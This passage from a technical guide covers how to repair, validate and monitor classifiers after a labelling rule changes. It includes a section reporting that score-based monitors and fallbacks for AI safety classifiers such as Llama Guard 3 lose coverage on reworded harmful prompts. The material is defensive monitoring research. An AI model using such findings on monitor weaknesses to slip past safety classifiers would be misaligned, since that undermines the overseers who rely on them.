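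### A platform that loosened its rules

In January 2025, Meta announced changes that would allow more speech and reduce wrongful removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* states that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by half, while the prevalence of violating content was largely unchanged in most problem areas. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* states that mistakes had fallen by more than 75%.

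Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports an exception, a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to more people sharing such content and partly to its own efforts to avoid mistakes.

The digital rights organisation SMEX objects that Meta makes fewer mistakes partly because it looks for fewer violations. If a platform cuts its removals from a million posts to 500,000 and 10% are still wrong, its mistakes fall from 100,000 to 50,000 without any improvement in the classifier. Precision is more informative, and Meta has since begun to publish it. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026 gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, but there is no comparable figure from before the change.

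The prevalence figures from before and after the policy change are also hard to compare. Meta defines prevalence as the percentage of times people see violating content. Posts allowed under the new rules no longer count as violating, so prevalence could stay the same while people see more of what the old rules prohibited. Labelling a sample of viewed posts under both the old and new rules would separate the effect of the rule change from changes in what people see.

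Meta will also change how it measures prevalence, using AI tools to help in future reports, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*. Comparing later figures with earlier ones would then require double labelling too, with the old and new methods.

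## Choosing a repair and the labels it needs

Once double labelling has shown how the old and new labels differ, a team has to decide how much of the old model to keep. The repairs that take the least work depend on the strongest assumptions. It makes sense to start with the easiest one that fits the recorded changes, and to try another if the evidence goes against it.

### From the recorded changes to a repair

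A team can work down this table and stop at the first row whose conditions hold.

| Repair | What must hold | What it costs | Sign that it was the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust scores and threshold | The label rule is the same, cases within each class look as before, and the old scores were calibrated | Very little, if the new base rate is known | Precision in an audit differs from the predicted figure by more than sampling error |
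| Recalibrate on new labels | The old scores still rank new positives above new negatives | New labels, including about 100 positives | Predictions are right on average but wrong within the disagreement set |
| Relabel the archive and refit | The archive contains the facts that the new rule uses, and old cases resemble current ones | Computer time, plus reviewers' time for clauses that need judgement | The refitted model does well on relabelled old cases and badly on current ones |
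| Collect new labels near the changed boundary | The revision is local, and its wording shows which cases it may affect | Tens to hundreds of labels | Errors increase among cases whose label did not change |
| Retrain | There are enough labels under the new rule for every class | Hundreds to thousands of labels, and a new validation | The new model does no better than the repaired old one on fresh cases |
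| Withdraw the model | No affordable repair beats the best fixed decision, or the inputs lack what the new rule depends on | Staff do the work without the model | Scores recorded silently would have led to better decisions than the staff made |

The order isn't strict. If a computer can apply the new rule to the archive, relabelling may take less work than recalibration, which otherwise needs fresh labels from reviewers. The number of labels needed for retraining also varies widely. Iqbal and colleagues needed anywhere from under 100 to many thousands to beat a typed decision model, depending on the task.

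A team may learn from one repair that it needs another. For example, the invented hospital moved its model to a new region when the guideline began to count mild cases. Recalibrating on new labels would make the probabilities correct, but even unflagged patients would then be above the threshold for follow-up, so the hospital would follow up everyone, as it would without a model. It needs a model that separates mild cases from healthy patients. If the old records include severity, the hospital can relabel them and refit the model. Otherwise, it needs new labels and should withdraw the model until it has them.

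### Why recalibration cannot change the order of cases

Recalibration normally replaces each score with an increasing function of itself, so a case that scored higher than another cannot score lower afterwards. The prior-odds correction works this way, and so do the recalibration methods that banks use, except those that apply a separate factor to each grade.

A new labeling rule can reverse the order in which cases should be ranked. Under the revised payment policy described earlier, a domestic payment of 6,000 from the customer's usual phone changes from positive to negative, and one of 4,000 from an unfamiliar device changes from negative to positive. Suppose the old model gives the larger payment 0.90 and the smaller one 0.20, and the two kinds are equally common. The correct probabilities are now 0 for the larger payment and 1 for the smaller. An increasing map cannot put the smaller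 payment above the larger one, so the best such map gives both 0.50. Any threshold that flags the smaller payment therefore also flags the larger one, which is now negative.

A calibration check would not reveal the problem, because half of the payments with a score of 0.50 are positive. AUROC on cases labelled under the new rule is a better test. Recalibrating with a strictly increasing map does not change AUROC, so if it is too low before, it will stay too low. When the disagreement set is small, the team should also compare predicted and observed rates within that set, since the overall AUROC may barely change.

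Removing the requirement that new scores rise with old ones helps only a little, because two cases with the same old score still get the same new score. Separating them requires the inputs, or the internal activations that the correction layer for safety classifiers uses.

If the model still ranks cases well, recalibrating it requires few labels. When positives are rare and the team fits only a constant, the constant's standard error on the log-odds scale is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of labelled positives. At 95% confidence, the corrected odds are therefore accurate to within a factor of about 1.2 with 100 positives and about 1.5 with 25. Fitting a slope as well requires more labels.

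### Relabelling from a written revision

When the ranking has changed but someone has written down the new rule, the revision itself can guide the repair. Lamaakal proposed a method for this in August 2026:

1. **Compare the two versions.** Software represents each rule as a diagram of conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not", matches the parts that are the same, and lists the edits. If it can't tell whether a condition is new or an edited old one, it records a deletion and an addition. This may lead to extra checking, but it doesn't hide a change.
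2. **Find the records that an edit could affect.** The system keeps a history of which conditions produced each label. It declares a record safe if an unchanged condition settles the result regardless of the edit, as a good explanation does for payments at the invented bank.
3. **Relabel the remaining records.** The computer applies the new rule where it can, and reviewers label a selection of the records that it can't decide.
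4. **Repair the model.** Training uses the records with new labels, together with a sample of safe records so that the model doesn't unlearn what is still correct.

A short proof supports the second step. If a record's final label changed, then at least one of its inputs changed, and so did an input to that input, and so on back to an edited condition. An "and" with an unchanged false input stays false, and an "or" with an unchanged true input stays true, so either one blocks a chain of changes. If every route from the edits to the label is blocked, the label is the same as before. Checking only the records with at least one unblocked route therefore finds every changed label, provided that the stored history is complete.

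Lamaakal compared the method with alternatives on the four datasets described earlier.

| Method | Accuracy under the new rule | Share of archive reprocessed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update on the most recent 20% of records | 88.5% | 20% | 389 s |
| Recheck the records the model is least sure of | 90.1% | 14.7% | 226 s |
| Rule-guided relabelling, then full retraining | 92.1% | 14.7% | 515 s |
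| Rule-guided relabelling and repair | 92.3% | 14.7% | 179 s |
| Relabel everything and retrain | 92.8% | 100% | 993 s |

The method came within half a point of full relabelling. The times are less certain, because the separate results for the four datasets average 120 and 894 seconds instead of 179 and 993. Either way, the method saves about 13 minutes of computer time. For a team that can relabel its whole archive automatically in a quarter of an hour, full relabelling is usually the better choice because it is simpler and slightly more accurate.

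The saving would matter much more if people had to check the records. At two minutes each, reviewing 100,000 records takes about 3,300 hours, and reviewing 14.7% of them takes 490. But the main results include no human labels. The benchmark's rules are scripts that run on stored data, with thresholds set at percentiles and conditions added or removed one at a time. Real definitions contain words such as "unexplained" and "unlikely to pay", and old records often lack the facts needed to apply them. Few organisations have stored the reasons behind each label.

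In Lamaakal's stress tests, when 80% of the records that needed checking required human judgement, F1 averaged over the classes was 82.5% with 4 labels and 88.4% with 64. When only 40% of the history was available, an approximate version of the method found about 83% of the changed records. The speed advantage was more than eightfold when a revision affected 5% of records, but could fall below twofold when it affected 70%.

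Even in the main tests, the method found only 94.6% of the affected records, although the proof guarantees all of them. The proof doesn't cover an implementation that stores an incomplete or compressed history. With 10.8% of records affected, missing 5.4% of those would leave about 6 obsolete labels per 1,000 records. That error would matter much more if 1% of the archive is positive than if half is. The recall figures need caution because rechecking a random 14.7% of records reportedly recovered 71.1% of the affected ones, when a random sample should contain only about 14.7% of them. The measure must therefore include something besides the share of affected records that each method rechecked.

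### Changing some answers and keeping the rest

A repair can also damage answers that were still correct. Lamaakal and colleagues studied this in image classifiers and proposed a method called SemReWrite. The classifiers compare an image with a written description of each category, so a team can change their behaviour by replacing the descriptions. SemReWrite uses the old and new descriptions and a few newly labelled images to estimate how likely the revision is to affect each image. It then makes a small correction to the classifier's internal representation of the image, correcting more strongly when the estimate is higher. Training rewards correct new answers, penalises old answers that conflict with them, and keeps the other answers close to the original model's.

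The study measures these effects separately. Rewrite accuracy is the share of correct answers among images whose label changed, and preservation accuracy is the share among the rest. Obsolete retention measures how far the model still gives answers that the revision made wrong. The results below use four new labels for each changed category. The last column shows the calculated overall accuracy if a revision changed the labels of 10% of images.

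| Method | Rewrite accuracy | Preservation accuracy | Obsolete retention | Overall, if 10% of labels change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 51.6% | 94.2% | 41.8% | 89.9% |
| New descriptions only | 65.8% | 92.5% | 29.7% | 89.8% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 84.7% | 80.1% | 13.6% | 80.6% |
| SemReWrite | 88.9% | 93.4% | 7.9% | 93.0% |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new definitions but harmed its other answers so much that leaving the model alone would have been better for a revision of this size. By these figures, fine-tuning raises overall accuracy only if the revision changes more than about 30% of labels. As the number of labels per changed category rose from 1 to 16, fine-tuning's rewrite accuracy rose from 74.2% to 90.1%, but its preservation accuracy fell from 84.8% to 74.2%. SemReWrite's preservation accuracy stayed above 92%.

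Removing SemReWrite's estimate of which images are affected lowered rewrite accuracy by only about one point, but it lowered preservation accuracy to 82.2%. Removing the penalty on old answers more than doubled obsolete retention, to 18.9%. A team that uses ordinary fine-tuning can apply the main idea by training on plenty of cases whose labels have not changed and testing the model on such cases separately.

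Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. The study reports an average overall accuracy of 87.9% for SemReWrite, which is lower than both its rewrite accuracy and its preservation accuracy. On one set of images, overall accuracy must lie between the two. The unchanged model's 51.6% is also surprisingly high, since a model that gives the old label is wrong about every image whose label changed. The difference between fine-tuning and selective repair is large enough to be credible, but the exact margins may not hold on other data.

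SemReWrite also needs a clear description of the revision. A deliberately vague one lowered its combined score, the harmonic mean of rewrite and preservation accuracy, from 91.1 to 82.4. More labels won't help if the inputs lack the information needed to make the new distinction. Lamaakal and colleagues give the example of separating commercial from private vehicles by their legal registration, which a photograph may not show. The team then has to add an input or withdraw the model.

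### Labels for a guarantee in every class

A repaired model's predictions may still be uncertain in many cases. The model can return a prediction set instead of a single label. This set is built to contain the true label at a stated rate, such as 90%. A sepsis model might return "sepsis", "no sepsis" or both, and a doctor could examine the patients for whom it returns both.

When positives are rare, a model can reach an overall rate of 90% while missing every positive, so Han and colleagues require the rate to hold for each class. In one test, they set the threshold for prediction sets on sketches and applied it to photographs. The sets contained the right label for 97.2% of photographs overall, but for only 45.6% in the worst of 345 categories. Setting a separate threshold for each category, still on sketches, raised the lowest category rate to 61.7%. But the average set grew from about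 5 labels to 14, and the rate in the weakest tenth of categories fell from 86.9% to 78.0%.

Labels from the target regime can provide the guarantee. For each class, the audit proposed by Han and colleagues collects target cases labeled with that class and ranks them by the model's score for it. It then sets a score threshold that enough of these cases pass to make it very likely that future cases will meet the stated rate. If a class has too few labels for any threshold to be safe, the audit includes it in every prediction set. The guarantee still holds, but the class's inclusion no longer indicates whether it is likely.

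By the formula given earlier, a 90% rate with a 5% risk of failure requires at least 42 labelled cases per class for two classes, 74 for 60 classes, and 91 for 345 classes. The number of cases needed per class grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of classes.

These minimums produce large sets. With 42 positives, the threshold has to admit even the worst-fitting of them. In a test with 60 human actions, 79 labels per class gave sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same labels, which offers no joint guarantee. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.25 times as large. Halving the permitted excess over the stated rate takes about four times as many labels. In July 2026, Han and colleagues proved that this rate of growth is unavoidable for methods that use one threshold per class and fix the number of labels for each class in advance. Two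 regimes whose correct thresholds differ slightly produce nearly identical labelled samples, and the number of cases needed to tell them apart is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. The logarithm arises because the audit has to succeed for every class at once.

Recalibrating the scores first with an increasing map would not reduce these numbers, because the cases would stay in the same order and the audit would return the same sets.

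Calibrating on a few target labels can work less well than calibrating on a large source archive. In the test with 60 actions, ordinary calibration on 19 target labels per class covered 75.7% of cases in the weakest tenth of classes, compared with 79.3% for calibration on source labels. It took about 42 target labels per class to match the source labels. In that test, the people performing the actions had changed but the definitions had not, so source labels would be less useful after a change in definitions.

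### Spending a small budget when positives are rare

Finding the positives usually takes more work than anything else. At a base rate of 2%, it takes about 2,700 random labels to have a 95% chance of finding at least 42 positives. Han and colleagues simulated 345 classes in which the most common was ten times as frequent as the rarest. With about 31,000 random labels, 59% of the classes had no usable threshold, although that many labels would have been enough if they had been divided equally among the classes.

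The written revision of the label definition can make the search more efficient. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are positive under a new rule, and can afford to label 1,000 claims. The model flags the 5,000 claims with the highest scores. These include 1,400 of the positives, so the model's true sensitivity is 70%.

| Group | Claims | Positives | Labels in a random sample | Labels in a targeted sample |
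|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 5,000 | 1,400 | 50 | 300 |
| Low score, near the changed boundary | 5,000 | 540 | 50 | 400 |
| Other low scores | 90,000 | 60 | 900 | 300 |
| Positives found, on average | | | 20 | 127 |
| Standard error of estimated sensitivity | | | 10 points | 6 points |

The targeted sample contains six times as many positives, which helps with recalibration or refitting. It also gives as accurate an estimate of sensitivity as about 3,200 random labels would, if the insurer weights each group by its real size.

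The targeted sample relies on the insurer being right about which claims the revision affects. If none of the 300 claims sampled from the largest group is positive, up to 1% of that group (900 claims) could still be positive. An insurer that doubts its reading of the new rule should move some labels from the boundary to this group. The insurer also can't use the 127 positives directly in the audit by Han and colleagues, because that audit assumes that the labelled cases from each class are a random sample of that class.

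A few well-chosen labels can help update the model more than many random ones. In Lamaakal's experiments, 4 labels chosen from uncertain cases that the revision might affect gave an average F1 of 84.4%, compared with 83.5% for 32 random labels. Eight labels chosen this way also did better than 32 chosen from uncertain cases across the whole archive.

If the budget still doesn't cover enough labels for a guarantee, the team can accept a weaker one. With two classes, the minimum falls from 42 positives to 20 if prediction sets may leave out the true label for 20% of each class instead of 10%. Whether a 20% miss rate is acceptable depends on the harm a miss causes, and a hospital screening for sepsis may reasonably decide not to use the model.

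## Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards

A repaired model that does well on stored records may still fail on live cases. Files may arrive in a different format, some fields may be empty at the moment of scoring, or the mix of cases may have changed again. A silent trial can reveal such problems before anyone relies on the model. In it, the model scores new cases as they arrive, but the people deciding those cases don't see the scores.

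### What silent trials have found

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original data but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney.

The infants in the trial were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, so the team first gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney. The AUROC rose only to 0.51. The main cause of the low AUROC was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and saving the new images as JPEGs before scoring raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The team had used the trial's cases to find this fix, so they could not use the same cases to test it independently. In a second silent trial, on 711 kidneys, the retrained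 model had an AUROC of 0.91.

The share of obstructed kidneys had also risen, from 11% in the original data to 26% in the first trial. A team that looked only at base rates might have applied a prior-odds correction, which would have left the AUROC at 0.50.

Other silent trials have found smaller problems. *DEPLOYR* reports that the AUROC of 12 models for laboratory predictions was generally several points lower on live data than on past data. One possible reason is that some information in the hospital's data warehouse wasn't available when the models made their predictions. The study recommends basing the final decision to launch on results from the silent trial.

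A silent trial can also measure the new base rate. In *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, 10.1% of 375 X-ray exams in a silent trial came from patients who deteriorated within 96 hours, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test set. If a model's scores reflected the earlier rate and nothing else had changed, correcting them for the new rate would multiply the odds by 0.44, so a score of 0.50 would become 0.31.

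The trial has to last long enough for outcomes to be known. If a label isn't final for 90 days, a team needs about four months to evaluate one month of cases. A longer trial can also show whether results are stable. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run covering 1,052 admissions, with results aggregated monthly.

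Hiding the scores from staff in a silent deployment prevents the model from influencing the outcomes used to judge it, but nobody learns how staff would respond to the alerts. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent deployment cannot directly show whether a tool reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time.

### Setting the acceptance checks

The team should write down the criteria for passing before it sees any results, because it is tempting to lower a standard that the model has failed to meet. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, developers at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation set performance targets relative to standard practice before they build a model. They also measure how many alerts there are per shift and how long each one takes to evaluate.

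Suppose an invented insurer runs a repaired model silently for a month. The model scores 20,000 claims and would have flagged 1,000. The insurer might have set these limits:

| Check | Condition for launch |
|---|---|
| Calibration under the new label rule | In each band of scores, the observed share of positives is compatible with the average score |
| Errors at the chosen threshold | Precision is clearly above 40%, and at most 1% of unflagged claims are positive |
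| Disagreement set | The model is right about at least 80% of these claims |
| Workload | Staff can review the alerts in nine hours a day |
| Current practice | The model finds more positives than staff do for the same number of reviews |

To check calibration, reviewers need labels for a random sample of claims from every score band. In a band with an average score of 0.20, 100 labels should include about 20 positives, but any number from 12 to 28 is consistent with good calibration, so small samples can reveal only large errors. The disagreement set needs its own sample for the same reason. If the model is right on 80 of 100 claims sampled from that set, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points.

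With 20 working days in the month, 1,000 alerts amount to 50 a day. Reviewing 50 alerts at ten minutes each takes about 8.3 hours, so the insurer needs slightly more than one full-time reviewer.

Comparing the model with current practice also does not always require labeling every claim. Suppose the model and staff using the existing method each pick out 1,000 claims, and 600 claims are in both sets. Those 600 add the same number of positives to both totals, so reviewers only have to label the 400 claims that the model alone flagged and the 400 that staff alone picked to learn which method finds more positives.

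### How many alerts to review

Suppose the insurer expects a precision of 60% and wants to detect a fall to 40%. With a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the fall if it has happened, the usual approximation gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.4 × 0.6)) / (0.6 − 0.4)]² = 37.1,

or 38 alerts after rounding up.

The exact calculation is slightly less favourable. Hutson (2025), in *Optimizing One-Sample Tests for Proportions in Single- and Two-Stage Oncology Trials*, explains that exact tests on small samples are often conservative because the number of successes can only be a whole number. With 38 alerts, the insurer would raise an alarm if 17 or fewer were correct, which gives a false-alarm rate of 4.1% and a power of 78%. To reach 80% power, the insurer would need 42 alerts and would raise an alarm if 19 or fewer were correct.

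This test is suitable for monitoring but not for acceptance, because failing to detect a fall in precision doesn't prove that precision is good. Before launch, the insurer should instead try to rule out a precision of 40%. A sample of 42 alerts is enough again, because 40% and 60% are equally far from 50%, and the model passes if at least 23 are correct. If 20 to 22 are correct, the test rules out neither 40% nor 60%, and the insurer needs a larger sample.

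Detecting smaller changes requires reviewing many more alerts. By the same approximation, it takes 151 alerts to detect a fall from 60% to 50% and 364 to detect a fall from 12% to 8%.

### Checking cases the model did not flag

Reviewing alerts cannot reveal missed positives, so the insurer also has to check a random sample of unflagged claims. As with double labelling, if reviewers check 300 claims and find no missed positives, the insurer can be 95% confident that they make up less than about 1% of unflagged claims. If reviewers find one, that limit rises to about 1.6%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a small study found no adverse events, and cite a similar warning about diagnostic tests with no false negatives.

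A limit of 1% still allows up to about 190 positives among the insurer's 19,000 unflagged claims. If 600 of the 1,000 alerts are correct, the model's sensitivity could be as low as 600/790, or 76%. Showing that sensitivity is at least 90% would take about 850 clean checks. The limit is much weaker for small groups. If only 30 of the 300 checked claims are in the disagreement set, up to 9.5% of the unflagged claims there could be positive.

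### Three kinds of monitor

After launch, the insurer can monitor the inputs, the scores or the errors.

| Monitor | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | New kinds of cases, missing fields, changed codes | Whether the change harms decisions |
| Score distribution | More high scores, more alerts | Whether the scores are still right |
| Labelled error rate | More mistakes under the rule that reviewers apply | Mistakes whose outcomes haven't arrived, and a new rule that reviewers haven't adopted |

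The first two checks cannot detect a change in the label definition alone, but they are still worth running because they need no labels and can reveal other problems within hours. They can find a broken data feed long before enough outcomes arrive to measure the error rate.

The size of a change in the inputs is also a poor guide to how much it harms a model's performance. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) tested how well a network recognized handwritten digits in images distorted in several ways. Shifting the digits sideways, which looks harmless to a person, was the only distortion in the main test that consistently harmed the network's performance.

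### An alarm that responds to harm

A team that tests fresh cases every month at the 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. Dividing the 5% among all the planned tests keeps that chance to 5% or less but makes real changes harder to detect.

Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed a sequential method that a team can check after every label. This is the origin of the risk-tracking approach that later studies build on:

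1. Choose a measure of error that has a fixed minimum and maximum, and a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.
2. Measure the error on labelled cases from before launch and calculate an upper confidence limit for it.
3. After each new label, calculate a lower confidence limit for the live error. This limit is wide enough to hold at every point in time at once.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the earlier upper limit plus the tolerance.

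Suppose the error rate in the silent trial is 10% and its upper limit is 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm sounds when the team can be confident that the live error is above 17.5%. However long the monitor runs, the probability that it ever raises a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. The team doesn't need to assume that the change is an input shift or a base-rate shift. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false positive, the team can track a weighted error instead, with 1 for a miss and 1/9 for a false positive.

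After a label-rule change, the guarantee holds only if both the silent-trial cases and the live cases are labelled under the new rule. The labelled live cases must also be a random sample that includes unflagged cases, or monitoring will track errors only among flagged cases.

The monitor tracks the average error since launch, so a long good period can delay an alarm when conditions drift. If the error rate is 10% for the first 1,000 labelled cases and then jumps to 30%, the average doesn't pass 17.5% until 600 more cases have arrived, even before allowing for statistical uncertainty. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every case and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. This gives a weaker guarantee, which covers only the average number of cases before a false alarm. To keep that average at 1,000 or more, each test needs a false-alarm probability of 0.1%.

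Labels made by another model can speed up the detection of harmful shifts. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a few true labels with many model-made ones in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They estimate the error from the model-made labels, then correct it by the average difference between the two kinds of label on cases that have both. The correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the labelling model is poor or still follows an old definition, as long as the true labels follow the current one.

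In a test with one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step, an image classifier's error passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, a modest improvement on the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which raised one at about step 800. A monitor without true labels raised no alarm during the test. Such monitors rely on the deployed model being suitably calibrated, which is hard to verify without labels. The team set the permitted false-alarm probability at 25%, so a stricter monitor would be slower.

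### How much unlabelled alarms can reveal

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, June 2026) tested alarms that use only a safety classifier's scores. The alarms compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. In each of 800 runs, the classifier received 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as reworded harmful requests.

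All 800 runs eventually produced an alarm, but only 694 (86.8%) counted as valid detections. In the other 106, the alarm came before the change, or the monitor also raised an alarm on a matching stream without a change. With the shorter window, the monitor took about 40 prompts on average to detect the change.

These results are weak evidence that the monitor can detect a loss of accuracy. The prompts were harmless before the change and mostly harmful after it, so the scores of a perfect classifier would have jumped too. Harmless traffic from several sources also raised the monitor's false-alarm rate 5.4-fold unless it was calibrated on representative traffic.

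Leong also tested an automatic fallback for use after an alarm. It returned prediction sets that were supposed to contain the right label 90% of the time, and abstained when a set contained both labels or neither. To adapt to the new prompts, it gave more weight to old labelled examples that resembled them. In at least 10 of 12 tests, the share of sets containing the right label stayed below 90%. The share was about 19% for Llama Guard 3 on reworded prompts.

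The weighting failed for three of the four classifiers because old and new prompts were so easy to tell apart that every old example received the same minimum weight. Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 dimensions helped on one kind of change, raising coverage for Llama Guard 3 from 55.5% to 88.5%. But the old examples were all harmless, and the new ones all counted as harmful. Weighting harmless examples can't show how a classifier scores harmful ones, so this kind of fallback needs some new labels.

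A December 2025 study, *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, gives more reason for optimism about unlabelled data. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues examined 239,246 admissions to a US hospital from 2008 to 2019 and grouped the years by how similar their data were. Separately, they trained models on each year to predict death in hospital, tested them on every other year, and grouped the years by the results. Both groupings split the period at about the time of the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes, and the match between them was statistically significant for nearly every measure.

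This supports using input statistics as an early warning of damage from a recording change. But the evidence comes from one hospital and one major break, and the study compared past data with past performance, so it didn't test whether an alarm would have come early enough to help. The dates were also uncertain by up to a year. Deaths stayed at about 2.9% of admissions, and death has the same definition under both coding systems, so the study offers no evidence that the method would detect a new label rule. Its analysis of changes in p(y|x) used labels, namely the recorded deaths.

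### Versioning the label rule

The people who change a labeling rule should record the change in the system. Each label's record should include the version of the rule used to assign it, the date of the decision and the length of the observation period. The model's record should list the rule version used for its training labels, calibration and threshold. Software can then open a review whenever new labels have a rule version that the model's record doesn't list.

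A label version should cover more than the official definition, because labels can also change when there is a new reviewers' manual, code list, labelling contractor or AI model that assists with labelling. Kwong and colleagues include changes in how data are defined and collected among the questions for a silent trial. A team can ask the same question at every scheduled review in case someone forgot to record a new version.

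When a new version appears, the team should:

1. List the edited clauses and the cases they might affect.
2. Double-label a sample under the old and new versions before the new one takes effect, if possible.
3. Choose a repair, or record why none is needed.
4. Repeat the acceptance checks under the new version.
5. Restart the error monitor with a new baseline, so that a change of definition doesn't look like a change in the model.

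### When to stop

The team should also decide before launch what will make it pause the model, who can order the pause and how staff will handle cases in the meantime. For the invented insurer, the conditions might be:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Alerts exceed the staff's capacity for three days in a row | Pause the alerts, as Michigan did, and look for the cause afterwards |
| The error monitor raises an alarm | Stop acting on scores until reviewers have examined recent errors |
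| A new label rule takes effect before the checks are complete | Use the model only for claims that the revision cannot affect |
| Fewer than 42 alerts or 300 unflagged claims have been reviewed in a quarter | Catch up within two weeks or pause |
| Expected cost is higher than that of the best fixed decision | Withdraw the model |

The fourth condition matters because an error monitor that receives no labels never raises an alarm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* suggests that sequential methods could also help judge whether the evidence about a system is still sufficient, but notes that no one has yet used them for this.

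These limits are matters of judgement. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched for peer-reviewed evidence on what happens to medical AI after development and found only 18 eligible studies, weighted towards radiology and wealthy countries. They conclude that monitoring was easier to act on when linked to corrective steps and clear governance, but warn that their findings are not validated standards.

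A paused model should return to silent mode and pass the acceptance checks again before staff resume using its scores. Staff also need enough practice with the manual procedure to take over at short notice, particularly if they have relied on the model for most of the work.
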